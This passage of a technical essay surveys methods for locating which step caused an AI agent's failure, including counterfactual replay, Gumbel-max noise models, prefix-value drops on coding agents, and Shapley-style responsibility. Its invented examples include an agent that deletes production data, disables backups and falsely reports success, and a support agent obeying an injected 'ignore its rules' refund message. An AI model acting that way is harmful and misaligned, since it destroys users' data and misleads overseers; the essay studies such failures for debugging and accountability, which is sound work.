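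The condition may be too strict for language models. Changing one step usually changes the text the model sees, and so its information state, at every later step. If the agent that schedules the same destructive job twice can still see the first command when it issues the second, removing the first changes the text, so only the first command can be part of the cause. If the first command is no longer in the text, both can be. A more workable condition might depend on whether the change in the text was relevant to the agent's choice, but that is much harder to establish than whether the text changed.

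### Fresh randomness or the run's own noise

If we let the agent choose again, we also have to decide what happens to chance events. Suppose a server timed out near the end of a run, as it does 5% of the time, and this alone made the run fail. If we replay with fresh randomness, 95% of replays succeed after almost any earlier change, however trivial, because the timeout usually doesn't happen again. If we keep the original random events, the server times out again, and only a change that deals with the timeout helps. We can use fresh randomness to estimate how the agent would usually do from that point, but we need the original random events to work out what would have happened on that occasion.

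However, as with the two data-recovery tools, the probabilities don't settle what the noise was. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* illustrates the problem with four possible outcomes. Suppose these are four commands that an agent might choose after reading a note about a database:

| Command | Probability after a false note | Probability after a correct note |
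|---|---|---|
| Delete | 25% | 0% |
| List the tables | 25% | 25% |
| Ask the user | 30% | 25% |
| Stop | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the agent read the false note and listed the tables, and we want to know what it would have done after the correct note. One possible model gives each command a part of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then draws a number in that range and runs the command whose part contains it. If the commands come in the order shown, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. After the correct note, that part of the range belongs to "ask the user", but if we put "stop" before "ask the user", it belongs to "stop". Both orders produce the same probabilities in the table, yet the first implies that the agent would certainly have asked and the second that it would certainly have stopped.

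The first answer is strange, because the correct note made asking less likely and didn't make listing the tables any less likely. A Gumbel-max model rules it out. It gives each option its own noise term and chooses the option with the highest total:

$$A = \arg\max_i \{\log p_i + g_i\}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the option's probability and each $u_i$ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. To infer the noise, we can draw many sets of $g_i$ and keep those that make the actual choice win. We then add them to the logarithms of the new probabilities and see which option wins.

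In such a model, option $j$ can replace the actual choice $i$ only if it became more likely relative to $i$, that is, if $p'_j/p_j > p'_i/p_i$. Here only stopping can replace listing the tables, because the probability of stopping grew by a factor of 2.5 while that of listing stayed the same. The probability that the agent would have listed the tables again is about 77%, and the probability that it would have stopped is about 23%. With fresh randomness, the probabilities are those in the last column of the table.

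Even within such a model, many values of the noise may be consistent with a run. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, sample from these values, calculate the agents' responsibility for each sample and take the average. Their experiments with card games showed that even with unlimited computing power, this average can fail to approximate the responsibility calculated from the true noise, because the run may contain too little information about the noise.

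A poor model of the environment can also mislead us, whatever we assume about noise. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a model from records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. According to the model, about 10% of the patients died but would probably have lived under a new treatment policy. In fact, the new policy was worse than the old one, partly because it stopped treatment when glucose was dangerously low. An agent's replay could go wrong in the same way if a simulated tool leaves out whatever made the real one fail.

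### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that uses the agent's own policy and fresh randomness. The tool allows five interventions at a chosen step: drawing the action again from the same policy, forcing a particular action, replacing the observation, editing the history, or switching models from that step on. After each intervention, it runs the agent forward several times and estimates how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval.

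To find the responsible step, the tool resamples each action in turn, keeping everything before it fixed. It therefore doesn't need to know the correct action, unlike *AgenTracer*, which Shah says replaces an action with a correct one. But resampling an early action also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant step can appear responsible. Suppose a three-step run fails, only step 2 affects the outcome, and the agent gets that step right half the time. Resampling step 2 makes half of the replays succeed, but so does resampling step 1, because the agent then gets another chance at step 2.

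Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the three-step run this is step 2, because redrawing step 3 does not rescue the run. His main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The agent has already decided by the time it calls the refund tool, so redrawing that call changes nothing, and the rule picks the step where it decided.

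The rule works less well if the agent has a small chance of rescuing itself late in the run. In our invented numbers for the database example, redrawing step 4 saves the data 10% of the time. With 20 replays, this effect would probably be too uncertain to count and the rule would pick step 2, but with several hundred, the effect would be clear and the rule would pick step 4. Collecting more data could therefore change which step we blame, even if the estimated effects stayed the same. Reporting the size of the effect at every step would be better.

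Shah tested the method on synthetic models in which he had planted the cause. In a three-step model with a pivotal middle step, the method found that step. Such tests are useful for checking whether the method does what its definition requires, but they don't show how well it works on real failures. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects.

The effects also include random variation from resampling the later steps. Shah says that reusing the same random numbers in both versions of a run could isolate a step's direct effect, but that this is hard once the agent reads different text in each. Even replaying a run exactly is difficult with hosted language models, because their outputs can vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from sampling. Replay was exact with a local model that processed one request at a time with a fixed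 random seed.

### Predictable faults

The main objection to using the agent's own policy is that it can miss predictable faults. Suppose an agent always deletes a table whose name ends in "_old" without looking inside. At step 9 it reaches a table called "customers_old", which the company still uses, and deletes it. If every run of the task reaches that table, the agent's chance of success was already zero at step 1, so a method that looks for a drop in that chance finds none at step 9. Drawing the action again doesn't help either, because the agent deletes the table every time. The same methods would blame step 9 if the agent made this mistake only half the time, and it seems wrong that they don't when it makes the mistake every time.

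The blame can also move to a reasonable earlier choice. Suppose that at step 1 the agent could either clean up the database by hand or run a safe script that does a mediocre job. Cleaning up by hand would be better if the agent did it carefully, but this agent is certain to delete "customers_old" if it does. If we assume the agent follows its own policy after step 1, choosing to work by hand reduces its chance of success to zero. Step 1 then gets the blame, even though a careful agent would have made the same choice and done the job well.

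Degrees of responsibility can have a similar problem. If the assassin would have poisoned the water only once, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives him responsibility 1. If he would have poisoned it at the next opportunity anyway, his responsibility falls to 1/2, because we have to change two of his actions to save the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't think an agent should get less responsibility for having a worse policy. They leave the agent's own background actions out of the count, so the assassin has responsibility 1 in both cases.

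Using the agent's own policy correctly shows that this agent was going to fail from the start. An engineer needs to know that, because retrying the task won't help until someone changes the policy. Step 9 appears faultless only when we compare it with what the agent would normally do there. If we force the agent to inspect the table instead, and then let its own policy continue, the table survives, assuming the agent acts on what it finds. So we can identify step 9 as a cause without assuming that the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. We would also blame step 9 if we assumed an ideal continuation, because success was possible until the deletion.

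### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers similarly disagree about whether to take an agent's future faults as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces its standard example, Professor Procrastinate, to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman). A student asks Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate could agree and review the paper, but if she agreed, she would choose not to review it.

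Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her, while actualists think she should decline, because declining would lead to a better result. Possibilism resembles assuming an ideal continuation, and actualism resembles letting the agent's own policy choose the remaining steps. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends a version of actualism in which the value of an option depends on everything that would happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later.

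The case for actualism is strongest when the stakes are high. If the student would die from the distress of getting no offer, it seems terrible for Procrastinate to agree when she won't write the review. A friend who knew this would surely advise her to decline. Possibilists can reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the review, but a conditional duty to decline given that she won't write it. They also distinguish good advice from true statements about duty. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should say "turn left", but the child still ought to turn right.

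Possibilists argue that people shouldn't escape a duty just because they are disposed to neglect it. Procrastinate could easily write the review, so excusing her from agreeing because she's lazy seems too lenient. Actualism can also recommend terrible acts. Imagine a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills nobody today, but nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today. He could choose to kill nobody on either day. Actualists say he should kill one person today, because fewer people would die.

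Jackson and Pargetter partly accept the possibilist's point. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reports, they separate how we evaluate options from which set of options we consider. If the options are agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If the options are whole courses of action, she ought to agree and then write the review. She can't do both, which looks like a contradiction. They reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that if she did agree and write the review, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write it after agreeing, so the reason for declining would disappear. She would then have done everything she ought to do. Their view requires giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

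This suggests that the agent's own policy can be a good guide to what it should do at step 1 without excusing what it does at step 9. If the agent is certain to delete the customer table when working by hand, an actualist would recommend the script. But an actualist wouldn't excuse the deletion, because at step 9 the agent can still inspect the table instead, with a better result. Likewise, once Procrastinate has agreed, both sides think she should write the review.

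Some philosophers take a middle position and treat a future fault as given only if the agent can't now prevent it. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course of action securable if the agent can form an intention now that would lead it to carry it all out. An AI agent might form such an intention by writing "inspect every table before deleting it" in its notes at step 1. If it would have followed that note at step 9, it could have secured a careful clean-up from the start, and we can fault it for choosing to work by hand without writing the note. If it would have ignored any note it could have written, the careful clean-up wasn't securable at step 1, and the agent should have used the script.

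## Measuring where the chance of success was lost

If we assume that the agent keeps its own policy after every step, we can measure how much each step cost it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this by restarting coding agents many times from points inside their own failed runs. Their basic quantity is the prefix value, the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given history:

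$$V(h_t) = \Pr[Y=1 \mid h_t,\ \pi,\ B-t].$$

Here $h_t$ is the history after step $t$, $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. $B$ is the maximum number of steps, so $B-t$ steps remain. $V(h_0)$ is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. After the last step $T$, $V(h_T)$ equals the outcome $Y$, which is 0 in a failed run.

The value drop is the fall in prefix value across one step. A step's share of the loss is its drop divided by the starting value:

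$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\Delta_t}{V(h_0)}.$$

When we add up the drops, each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(h_0) - V(h_T) = V(h_0).$$

The drops of a failed run therefore sum to the starting value, and the shares sum to 1. (If the agent had no chance to begin with, the shares are undefined.)

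In the database example, let success mean that the customers' data isn't permanently lost. The invented numbers in the previous section assumed that the agent would nearly always turn off the backups. Suppose now that it sometimes leaves them on:

| Step | Action | Value afterwards | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.8 | | |
| 1 | Reads the configuration file | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Mistakes production for test | 0.3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
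| 3 | Turns off the backups | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| 4 | Deletes the data | 0 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 5 | Reports success | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent nearly always reads the file, so step 1 changes nothing. After the mistake at step 2, the data can still survive if the agent notices the customer records before deleting them (probability 0.2) or deletes them while the backups are still running (probability 0.1). After step 3, the data can no longer be restored, and after step 4, it is too late for the agent to notice the records. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, steps 2, 3 and 4 each had responsibility 1. Value drops distinguish these steps because they measure how much each one reduced the agent's remaining chance of success.

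The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, and the point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays at or below a small threshold $\epsilon$:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \Delta_t, \qquad t_{\mathrm{pnr}} = \min\{t : V(h_s) \le \epsilon \text{ for all } s \ge t\}.$$

The decisive step here is step 2. The point of no return is step 4 at a threshold of 0.15, but it would be step 3 at 0.2.

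A drop can also be negative, because agents sometimes improve their position. In one of the runs that Shen and colleagues studied, 2 of 8 restarts from step 60 succeeded, compared with all 8 from step 70. Suppose that after step 2 our agent listed the tables, which raised its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, and then deleted the data anyway with the backups off. The mistake would have a share of 62.5%, the listing −50% and the deletion 87.5%. Shares don't show the size of the loss. If the agent had only a 5% chance at the start and lost it all in one step, that step would have a share of 100%.

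### Choice and luck

A step includes both an action and the observation that follows, so a drop in value can combine a bad choice with bad luck. Suppose an agent with a 0.8 chance of success downloads a library from an unreliable mirror instead of the official site. Three times in four, the download works and the agent's chance of success stays at 0.8. Otherwise, the file arrives corrupted and the agent's chance falls to 0.4.

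Averaged over both results, the agent's chance after choosing the mirror is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. This is the action value, written $Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)$: the chance of success once the agent has chosen the action $a_t$ but before it sees the result. We can use it to split the drop in two:

$$\Delta_t = \underbrace{V(h_{t-1}) - Q(h_{t-1}, a_t)}_{\text{choice}} + \underbrace{Q(h_{t-1}, a_t) - V(h_t)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

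If the file is corrupted, the drop of 0.4 consists of 0.1 from the choice and 0.3 from bad luck. If the download works, 0.1 of good luck cancels the 0.1 from the choice, and the drop is zero. The choice was equally bad both times, but the value drop overestimates its effect in the first case and misses it in the second.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derived a general version of this split for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. They treat the environment's randomness as the actions of an imaginary second agent called "nature". The total reward in a run equals the average reward from the starting point, plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effects of nature's actions (luck). In their simplest example, two people each choose numbers for a fair lottery, and one wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected reward, so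 the difference in outcome is all luck.

For a failed run, the losses from choice and the losses from luck add up to the starting value. The losses from choice are guaranteed to add up to it alone only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, an agent can fail without making any choice worse than its average.

That average is over the agent's own policy. If a language model draws a rare, bad command from its policy, the loss counts as due to choice, even though the draw was random. An agent that always used the unreliable mirror would already have had a 0.7 chance of success before the download, so using the mirror would not lower that chance, which is the problem of predictable faults again.

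We also have to decide which facts to treat as settled when the run began. Suppose, as before, that a careless employee had labelled the production database "test". If every replay restores the misleading file, the agent's chance of success is low from the start, and reading the file doesn't lower it. If we instead average over the files the company might have written, the agent starts with a better chance and loses much of it at step 1, when it reads the misleading file. That loss would be bad luck, since the agent was right to read the file.

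### Restarting coding agents

Shen and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which tests check whether the agent has fixed the bug. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps, and succeeded in 68% of the runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times, because if it always fails a task, it has no chance of success to lose.

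To restore the state before a step, they reran the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the new output with the old. They discarded the run if the outputs differed in more than trivial ways, such as timestamps. About three quarters of the runs passed this check, which left 47 runs where the agent had failed its task. The check also removes most of the randomness from the environment, so the measured drops in the chance of success should mainly reflect the agent's choices.

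They first restarted the agent eight times from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where the success rates at neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they tested points in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then increased the number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop to 32. They counted a step as the point of no return only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the agent's chance of success was below 0.15. No successes in 24 restarts meets this requirement, because the bound is then 0.10, but a single success raises it to 0.19. Analysing each failed run took 331 restarts on average, about 55 of which were used only to test steps that annotators had labelled as mistakes.

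### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one drop makes up at least half the sum of all the drops, and an erosion otherwise. They classified 17 of the 47 failures as cliffs and 30 as erosions, so in a typical failure no single step accounts for most of the loss.

One of the cliffs occurred during a failed attempt to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. After step 5, where the agent read the relevant code, 9 of 32 restarts succeeded. At step 6 it decided that the problem must be in a different part of the library and searched for that part, and after this step none of 32 restarts succeeded. The search was harmless, but the agent had committed to a wrong idea, much as ours did at step 2 of the database example. An erosion occurred in a task on SymPy, an algebra library. Six of 8 restarts succeeded from step 5, and the agent's chance of success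 then declined over more than twenty steps while it pursued a mistaken theory about one function.

The decisive step usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agent was reading in 81% of decisive steps, but that is only slightly above the 75% for all steps. The point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the decisive step on cliffs and 13 steps after it on erosions.

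The researchers repeated the study with a weaker agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 34% of its runs. Of its 60 failed runs, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosions, and the median decisive step came 27% of the way through. The agreement between the two agents' results is encouraging, but both models belong to the same family, ran in the same software and attempted the same tasks, so we don't know whether agents that do other kinds of work also lose their chances so early.

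The decisive step is also hard to locate exactly. To test their method, Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve of values as the truth, simulated the restarts 20 times, and searched for the largest drop each time. They found the exact step in only 28% of these repetitions, and a step within three of it in 47%. The search did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosions (22%). A success rate estimated from 32 restarts has a standard error of about 0.08, so when a run has several modest drops, chance can easily determine which looks largest. The real measurements were often less precise, because only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 restarts on both sides of the reported drop.

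Their curve fitting adds another distortion because they used curves that can never rise, to avoid mistaking noise for losses. This makes the largest drop easier to find, but it also flattened two recoveries too large to be noise, including the one between steps 60 and 70.

### Labelled steps against measured drops

Many studies of failure attribution rely on annotators' labels rather than restarts. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to read each run and mark the earliest error, if any. The models marked 162 errors in the main agent's 47 failed runs. Only 7 of these labels fell on the decisive step, or within the short interval that contained it when the researchers couldn't narrow it down further. Another 67 came before it, 45 between it and the point of no return, and 43 after the point of no return.

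These figures overstate the disagreement, because even perfect labels would often miss a decisive step that the researchers had misplaced. It is better to test whether the agent's chance of success fell at the labelled step. The researchers restarted the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each of 95 labelled steps. The success rate didn't fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4.

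A person with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the same failed runs and found an error in 23 of them. Two of these labels fell on the decisive step and 10 came after the point of no return. The success rate didn't fall at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers had measured directly. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, followed the same instructions as the person and did no better, with 1 of its 19 labels on the decisive step. These are the only two annotators from outside OpenAI, and with one human we can't tell how much people would agree.

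The direct test can miss small drops. The researchers report that 16 restarts are the fewest that can distinguish a drop of 0.3 from no drop, so some of the 64 steps may have slightly lowered the agent's chance of success. This matters a good deal for erosions, where the whole loss consists of small drops. A more forgiving measure is the share of the total loss that occurred within one step of the label. That share was 16% for the two best models, 14% for the person and 4% for a step picked at random.

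I think the results show that labels are a poor guide to when an agent lost its chance of success. The labelled steps may still have been errors. The models were told to count a thought or action as an error if it was wrong given the evidence available at that point and contributed to the failure. If an agent makes such an error in every run, the error doesn't lower the prefix value. An agent can also start acting on a wrong diagnosis long before it states that diagnosis in full. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first spelled out its mistaken theory, but by then it had almost no chance of succeeding.

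### What restarting gains

Prefix values can also help decide when to restart a run. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, would have a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They estimated that restarting there would raise the main agent's success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, compared with 56% for restarting at the decisive step and 53% at the point of no return. Restarting at the steps that the OpenAI models labelled would lower it to between 36% and 41%.

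This comparison depends on an assumption that favours the measured points. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a rule based on prefix values would never restart a run that was going to succeed, but they did count these needless restarts for the labels. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, found errors in 8 of 10 successful runs, and each of those labels would have triggered a needless restart.

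Among the failed runs, restarting at either model's labels would succeed 32% of the time, slightly more than the 29% for the restart point. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would do better still, at 37%. So for these two models, the whole disadvantage comes from not knowing which runs will fail. The two older models, by contrast, often found no error, and when they did, it was usually so late that a fresh run had too few steps left.

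The researchers also actually restarted the agent, eight times for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. Of these 240 new runs, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. In 13 of the 30 cases the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, and the two rates were close, at 26% for the new runs and an estimated 27% for continuing. The gain came from the other 17 cases, where 49% of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 25% or so for continuing.

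For the weaker agent, the estimated gain at the restart point was only 5 percentage points, because a fresh run was less likely to succeed and often needed most of the 100 steps. Running hundreds of restarts to decide whether to restart once is impractical, so engineers would need a way to estimate prefix values with much less compute before they could use them while an agent is working.

### Estimating a point of no return

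The point of no return is easier to establish than the decisive step because we only need evidence that the agent's chance of success stays low, and don't have to rank several noisy drops. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) estimated it for a simulated robot arm using only four continuations from each point tested. The arm ran on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm attempted ten kinds of household task, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, and failed in about half of 500 runs.

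For 51 of the failed runs, the researchers restored the simulator at selected moments, 838 in all, and let the robot continue four times from each. They placed the point of no return at the earliest tested moment after which the estimated chance of success never exceeded 0.1, which means that all four continuations failed at every later tested moment. Four failures are weak evidence by themselves, since a robot with a 25% chance of success would fail four times in a row about 32% of the time. A long series of later moments with no successes is stronger evidence, but the exact position of the point remains uncertain.

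Rogers and colleagues tested whether an alarm based on the model's internal activity could predict failures early enough to be useful. An alarm may come well before the end of a run and still be too late to save it. At a low threshold, the alarm went off before the point of no return in 88% of failed runs, but also in 64% of successful ones. At a high threshold, these figures fell to 33% and 14%.

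Their continuations differed slightly from the robot's own policy. In the original runs, the robot always made the movement that the model rated highest, so an exact replay would have ended in the same failure. The researchers therefore had the robot choose movements at random, according to the model's probabilities. In one run, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some of the random continuations freed it. This made the point of no return look later than it was for the original robot. In other situations, random movements made the robot drop things more often, which would make the point of no return look earlier.

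The limit on steps can also distort the results, because a late drop may mean only that the agent was running out of time. With fewer than 100 steps left, only 0.2% of the robot's continuations succeeded, whatever state it was in. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 from their main comparison. In the coding study, 31% of the main agent's restarts ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues checked ten runs by giving this agent the full 100 steps again after each restart, and the largest drop moved later in four of them. For the weaker agent, it moved later in all ten.

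### Steps after the point of no return

Once the agent's chance of success has permanently fallen to zero, it can't drop any further, so no later step receives any share of the loss. In the database example, the false report at step 5 gets 0%.

With a threshold above zero, this is only roughly true. If an agent starts with a chance of 0.25 and still has 0.15 at the point of no return, the later steps account for 60% of the loss. In 4 of the main agent's 47 failed runs, the decisive step came after the point of no return. In two of those, the agent's chance was so low that the point of no return was step 0.

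If the agent had no chance left, it makes sense to give later steps no share, because an engineer who wants to prevent the failure should look at what the agent did earlier. But a step can do harm without affecting the outcome we chose to measure. If the agent deleted a second company's data at step 6, that deletion would rightly receive no share of the first company's loss, but it would still be harmful. The false report could also do damage by delaying the company's response. We can account for these harms by measuring each outcome separately. If the outcome is that the company learns of the loss within an hour, step 5 may well have the largest drop.

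In cases of preemption, value drops show when the agent lost its chance of success but not which step caused the outcome. If nobody would ever have cancelled the job due to wipe the table at midnight, the agent's chance of keeping the records fell to zero when it scheduled the job. The manual wipe at 23:00 then gets no share, even though it caused the loss. Saving the sales report in the wrong folder gets no share either, because the agent had already destroyed the figures.

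A point of no return may also reflect the agent's habits more than its situation. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a stricter idea, the dead-end, which a patient reaches when no treatment can lead to recovery, even if many treatment decisions remain before death. Our agent reaches a dead-end when it deletes the only copy of the data. The agent in the Matplotlib run hadn't reached one at step 6, because it had only run a search. It could have returned to the right part of the code at any of the next 51 steps, but in 32 restarts it never went on to fix the bug. Giving those 51 steps no share of the responsibility is correct as a forecast of what this agent would do, but it is a strange way to judge them.

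Such steps can still be worth correcting. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes a method for training small web-browsing agents on their own failed runs. A stronger model finds where the run went wrong and rewrites the agent's response at every step from there to the end. The small agent therefore also learns how to act in situations it would have avoided by acting well earlier.

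## Dividing responsibility among steps that interact

A value drop measures how much a step lowered the agent's expected return, given everything that had already happened. When two errors interact, the drop from each depends on whether the agent has already made the other, so the order of the errors affects the size of each drop. Two cases illustrate this. In both, an agent can make two errors, each with probability 0.2 regardless of the other, and it makes both.

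In case A, the run fails only if both errors occur. The agent turns off the backups and later deletes the wrong table, which the company could have restored from a backup. In case B, either error alone makes the run fail. The agent enters the wrong account number and then the wrong amount in a payment form, and the bank would reject the payment for either mistake.

Correcting only one error at a time gives misleading results in both cases. In case A, correcting either error saves the data, so each looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to two failures when there was only one. In case B, the bank still rejects the payment if we correct only one error, so neither looks responsible, although the agent did nothing else wrong. We also have to test correcting both errors together.

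### Three divisions of the same two errors

On Chockler and Halpern's scale of $1/(k+1)$, each error in case A has degree 1, because the outcome depends on it without any other change. In case B, the outcome depends on each error only after the other is corrected, so each has degree 1/2.

The Shapley value comes from economics, where it divides a profit among people who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the run fails when we keep only the errors in the set $S$ and correct the rest, and 0 if it succeeds. We start from a run with no errors, put the errors back one at a time, and note how much each one changes $v$. An error's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which we could put the errors back:

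$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ errors, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the errors in $S$ come before error $i$. The run starts to fail at the second error we put back in case A, and at the first in case B. Each error comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each gets 1/2 in both cases.

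The value drops come from changes in the agent's chance of success. In case A, this chance starts at 0.96 because both errors occur together only 4% of the time. Turning off the backups lowers it to 0.8, and deleting the table lowers it to 0. In case B, the chance starts at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and the wrong account number lowers it to 0.

| Method | A: backups off | A: table deleted | B: wrong account | B: wrong amount |
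|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of value drops | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

The degree of responsibility shows how much we would have had to repair. A degree of 1 means that correcting the step alone would have been enough, and 1/2 means that we would have had to correct one other step too. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in checking computer systems. If a system has to reach a certain condition at some point and three of its states satisfy that condition, each state has degree 1/3, and the system still meets the requirement if any two of them fail.

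However, *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) points out that this measure ignores how many smallest sets of changes there are. Suppose a failed run contains twelve errors, and it would have succeeded if the agent had avoided both of the first two, or any three of the other ten. The first two errors each have degree 1/2, and the others each have degree 1/3. The Shapley value reverses this ranking, giving 1/22 to each of the first two and 1/11 to each of the others, because there are many ways to choose three errors from ten. The degree is more useful for finding the smallest repair, and the Shapley value is more useful for judging how often correcting an error would help.

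The Shapley value doesn't distinguish case A from case B, so an engineer who sees two shares of 1/2 can't tell whether correcting one error would be enough.

Value drops show when the agent lost its chance of success, which the other two measures don't. But the only reason the wrong amount gets no share is that it came second. If the amount had come first on the form, the shares would be reversed. In case A, the shares also depend on how likely the later error was. If the agent deleted the wrong table 90% of the time instead of 20%, turning off the backups would get an 88% share and the deletion 12%.

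### How the Shapley value relates to value drops

The two methods are closely related if we draw the other steps again from the agent's policy, as Shah does in his tool's Shapley test, instead of correcting them. Then $v(S)$ is the probability of failure when we keep only the errors in $S$. In case A it is 0.04 with neither error kept, 0.2 with either one and 1 with both. If we put the errors back in the order they happened, turning off the backups adds 0.16 and deleting the table adds 0.8, which are the value drops. In the reverse order, the deletion adds 0.16 and turning off the backups adds 0.8. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each error gets 0.48, or half of the total.

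Value drops use only the order in which the steps happened, while the Shapley value gives every order equal weight. The Shapley value therefore needs combinations that value drops never use, such as keeping a late step while correcting an earlier one. In the database example, we would have to correct the misidentification at step 2 and keep the deletion at step 4. The formula doesn't determine what keeping a later step means here. If we keep the literal commands, step 2 gets no responsibility and steps 3 and 4 get 1/2 each. If the later steps instead apply to whichever database step 2 identified as the test one, the loss requires all three steps and each gets 1/3.

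The value a step receives also depends on what replaces it. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the Shapley value to the steps of an agent's written instructions, rather than the steps of a run, by removing some and measuring how well the agent does without them. When the steps depend closely on each other, removing one can make the whole procedure fail. A large value may then show only that the procedure needed some step in that position, not that this one was especially useful.

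### Preemption again

The three methods differ most when an agent schedules a job to wipe a table at midnight and then wipes it by hand at 23:00. If nobody would have cancelled the job, the value drops attribute the whole loss to scheduling it, while the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each action. The schedule's degree of responsibility is 0 if the model includes whether the job found the table. The manual wipe's degree is 1 if we allow the possibility that the job misses a table that is there, and 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable. Chockler and Halpern get the same two values for Suzy, whose rock reached the bottle before Billy's.

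Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, defend giving Suzy and Billy equal shares of responsibility. To clear Billy, we have to imagine that he throws and misses, but the miss isn't anyone's choice. They compare two assassins who shoot the same person at the same time without knowing about each other. They argue that both would be morally and legally responsible, even if physics determines whose bullet arrives first.

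I find this convincing about how much to blame the assassins, but not about who killed the victim. If each assassin thought the two bullets were equally likely to arrive first, Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame would also be the same for both, without implying that both bullets killed him. An engineer who wants to know what destroyed a table loses information when half the responsibility is given to a job that deleted nothing.

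### Backward responsibility

Researchers in formal verification, who check mathematical models of computer systems, have developed a version of the Shapley value that handles sequences of choices more carefully. Their models are transition systems, maps of the states a system can be in and the moves available from each. Forward responsibility measures how much influence each state has over all possible runs, while backward responsibility measures it for a single failed run. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extended the backward measure to a wider range of goals.

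The method considers sets of states, called coalitions. For each coalition, it keeps only the move the run took at every state on the failed run that is outside the coalition. All moves remain available at the coalition's states, and the method checks whether some choice of those moves guarantees success. The coalition gets a value of 1 if so and 0 if not. The Shapley value then uses these values to divide responsibility among the states.

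We also need an assumption about how the system acts in states that are neither on the run nor in the coalition. In the optimistic game, it acts in those states to avoid the failure, and in the pessimistic game it acts to cause the failure. These assumptions resemble the ideal and worst-case continuations in a replay, but apply only where the system leaves the recorded run.

Take a small graph based on the database example, with three states where the agent has a choice:

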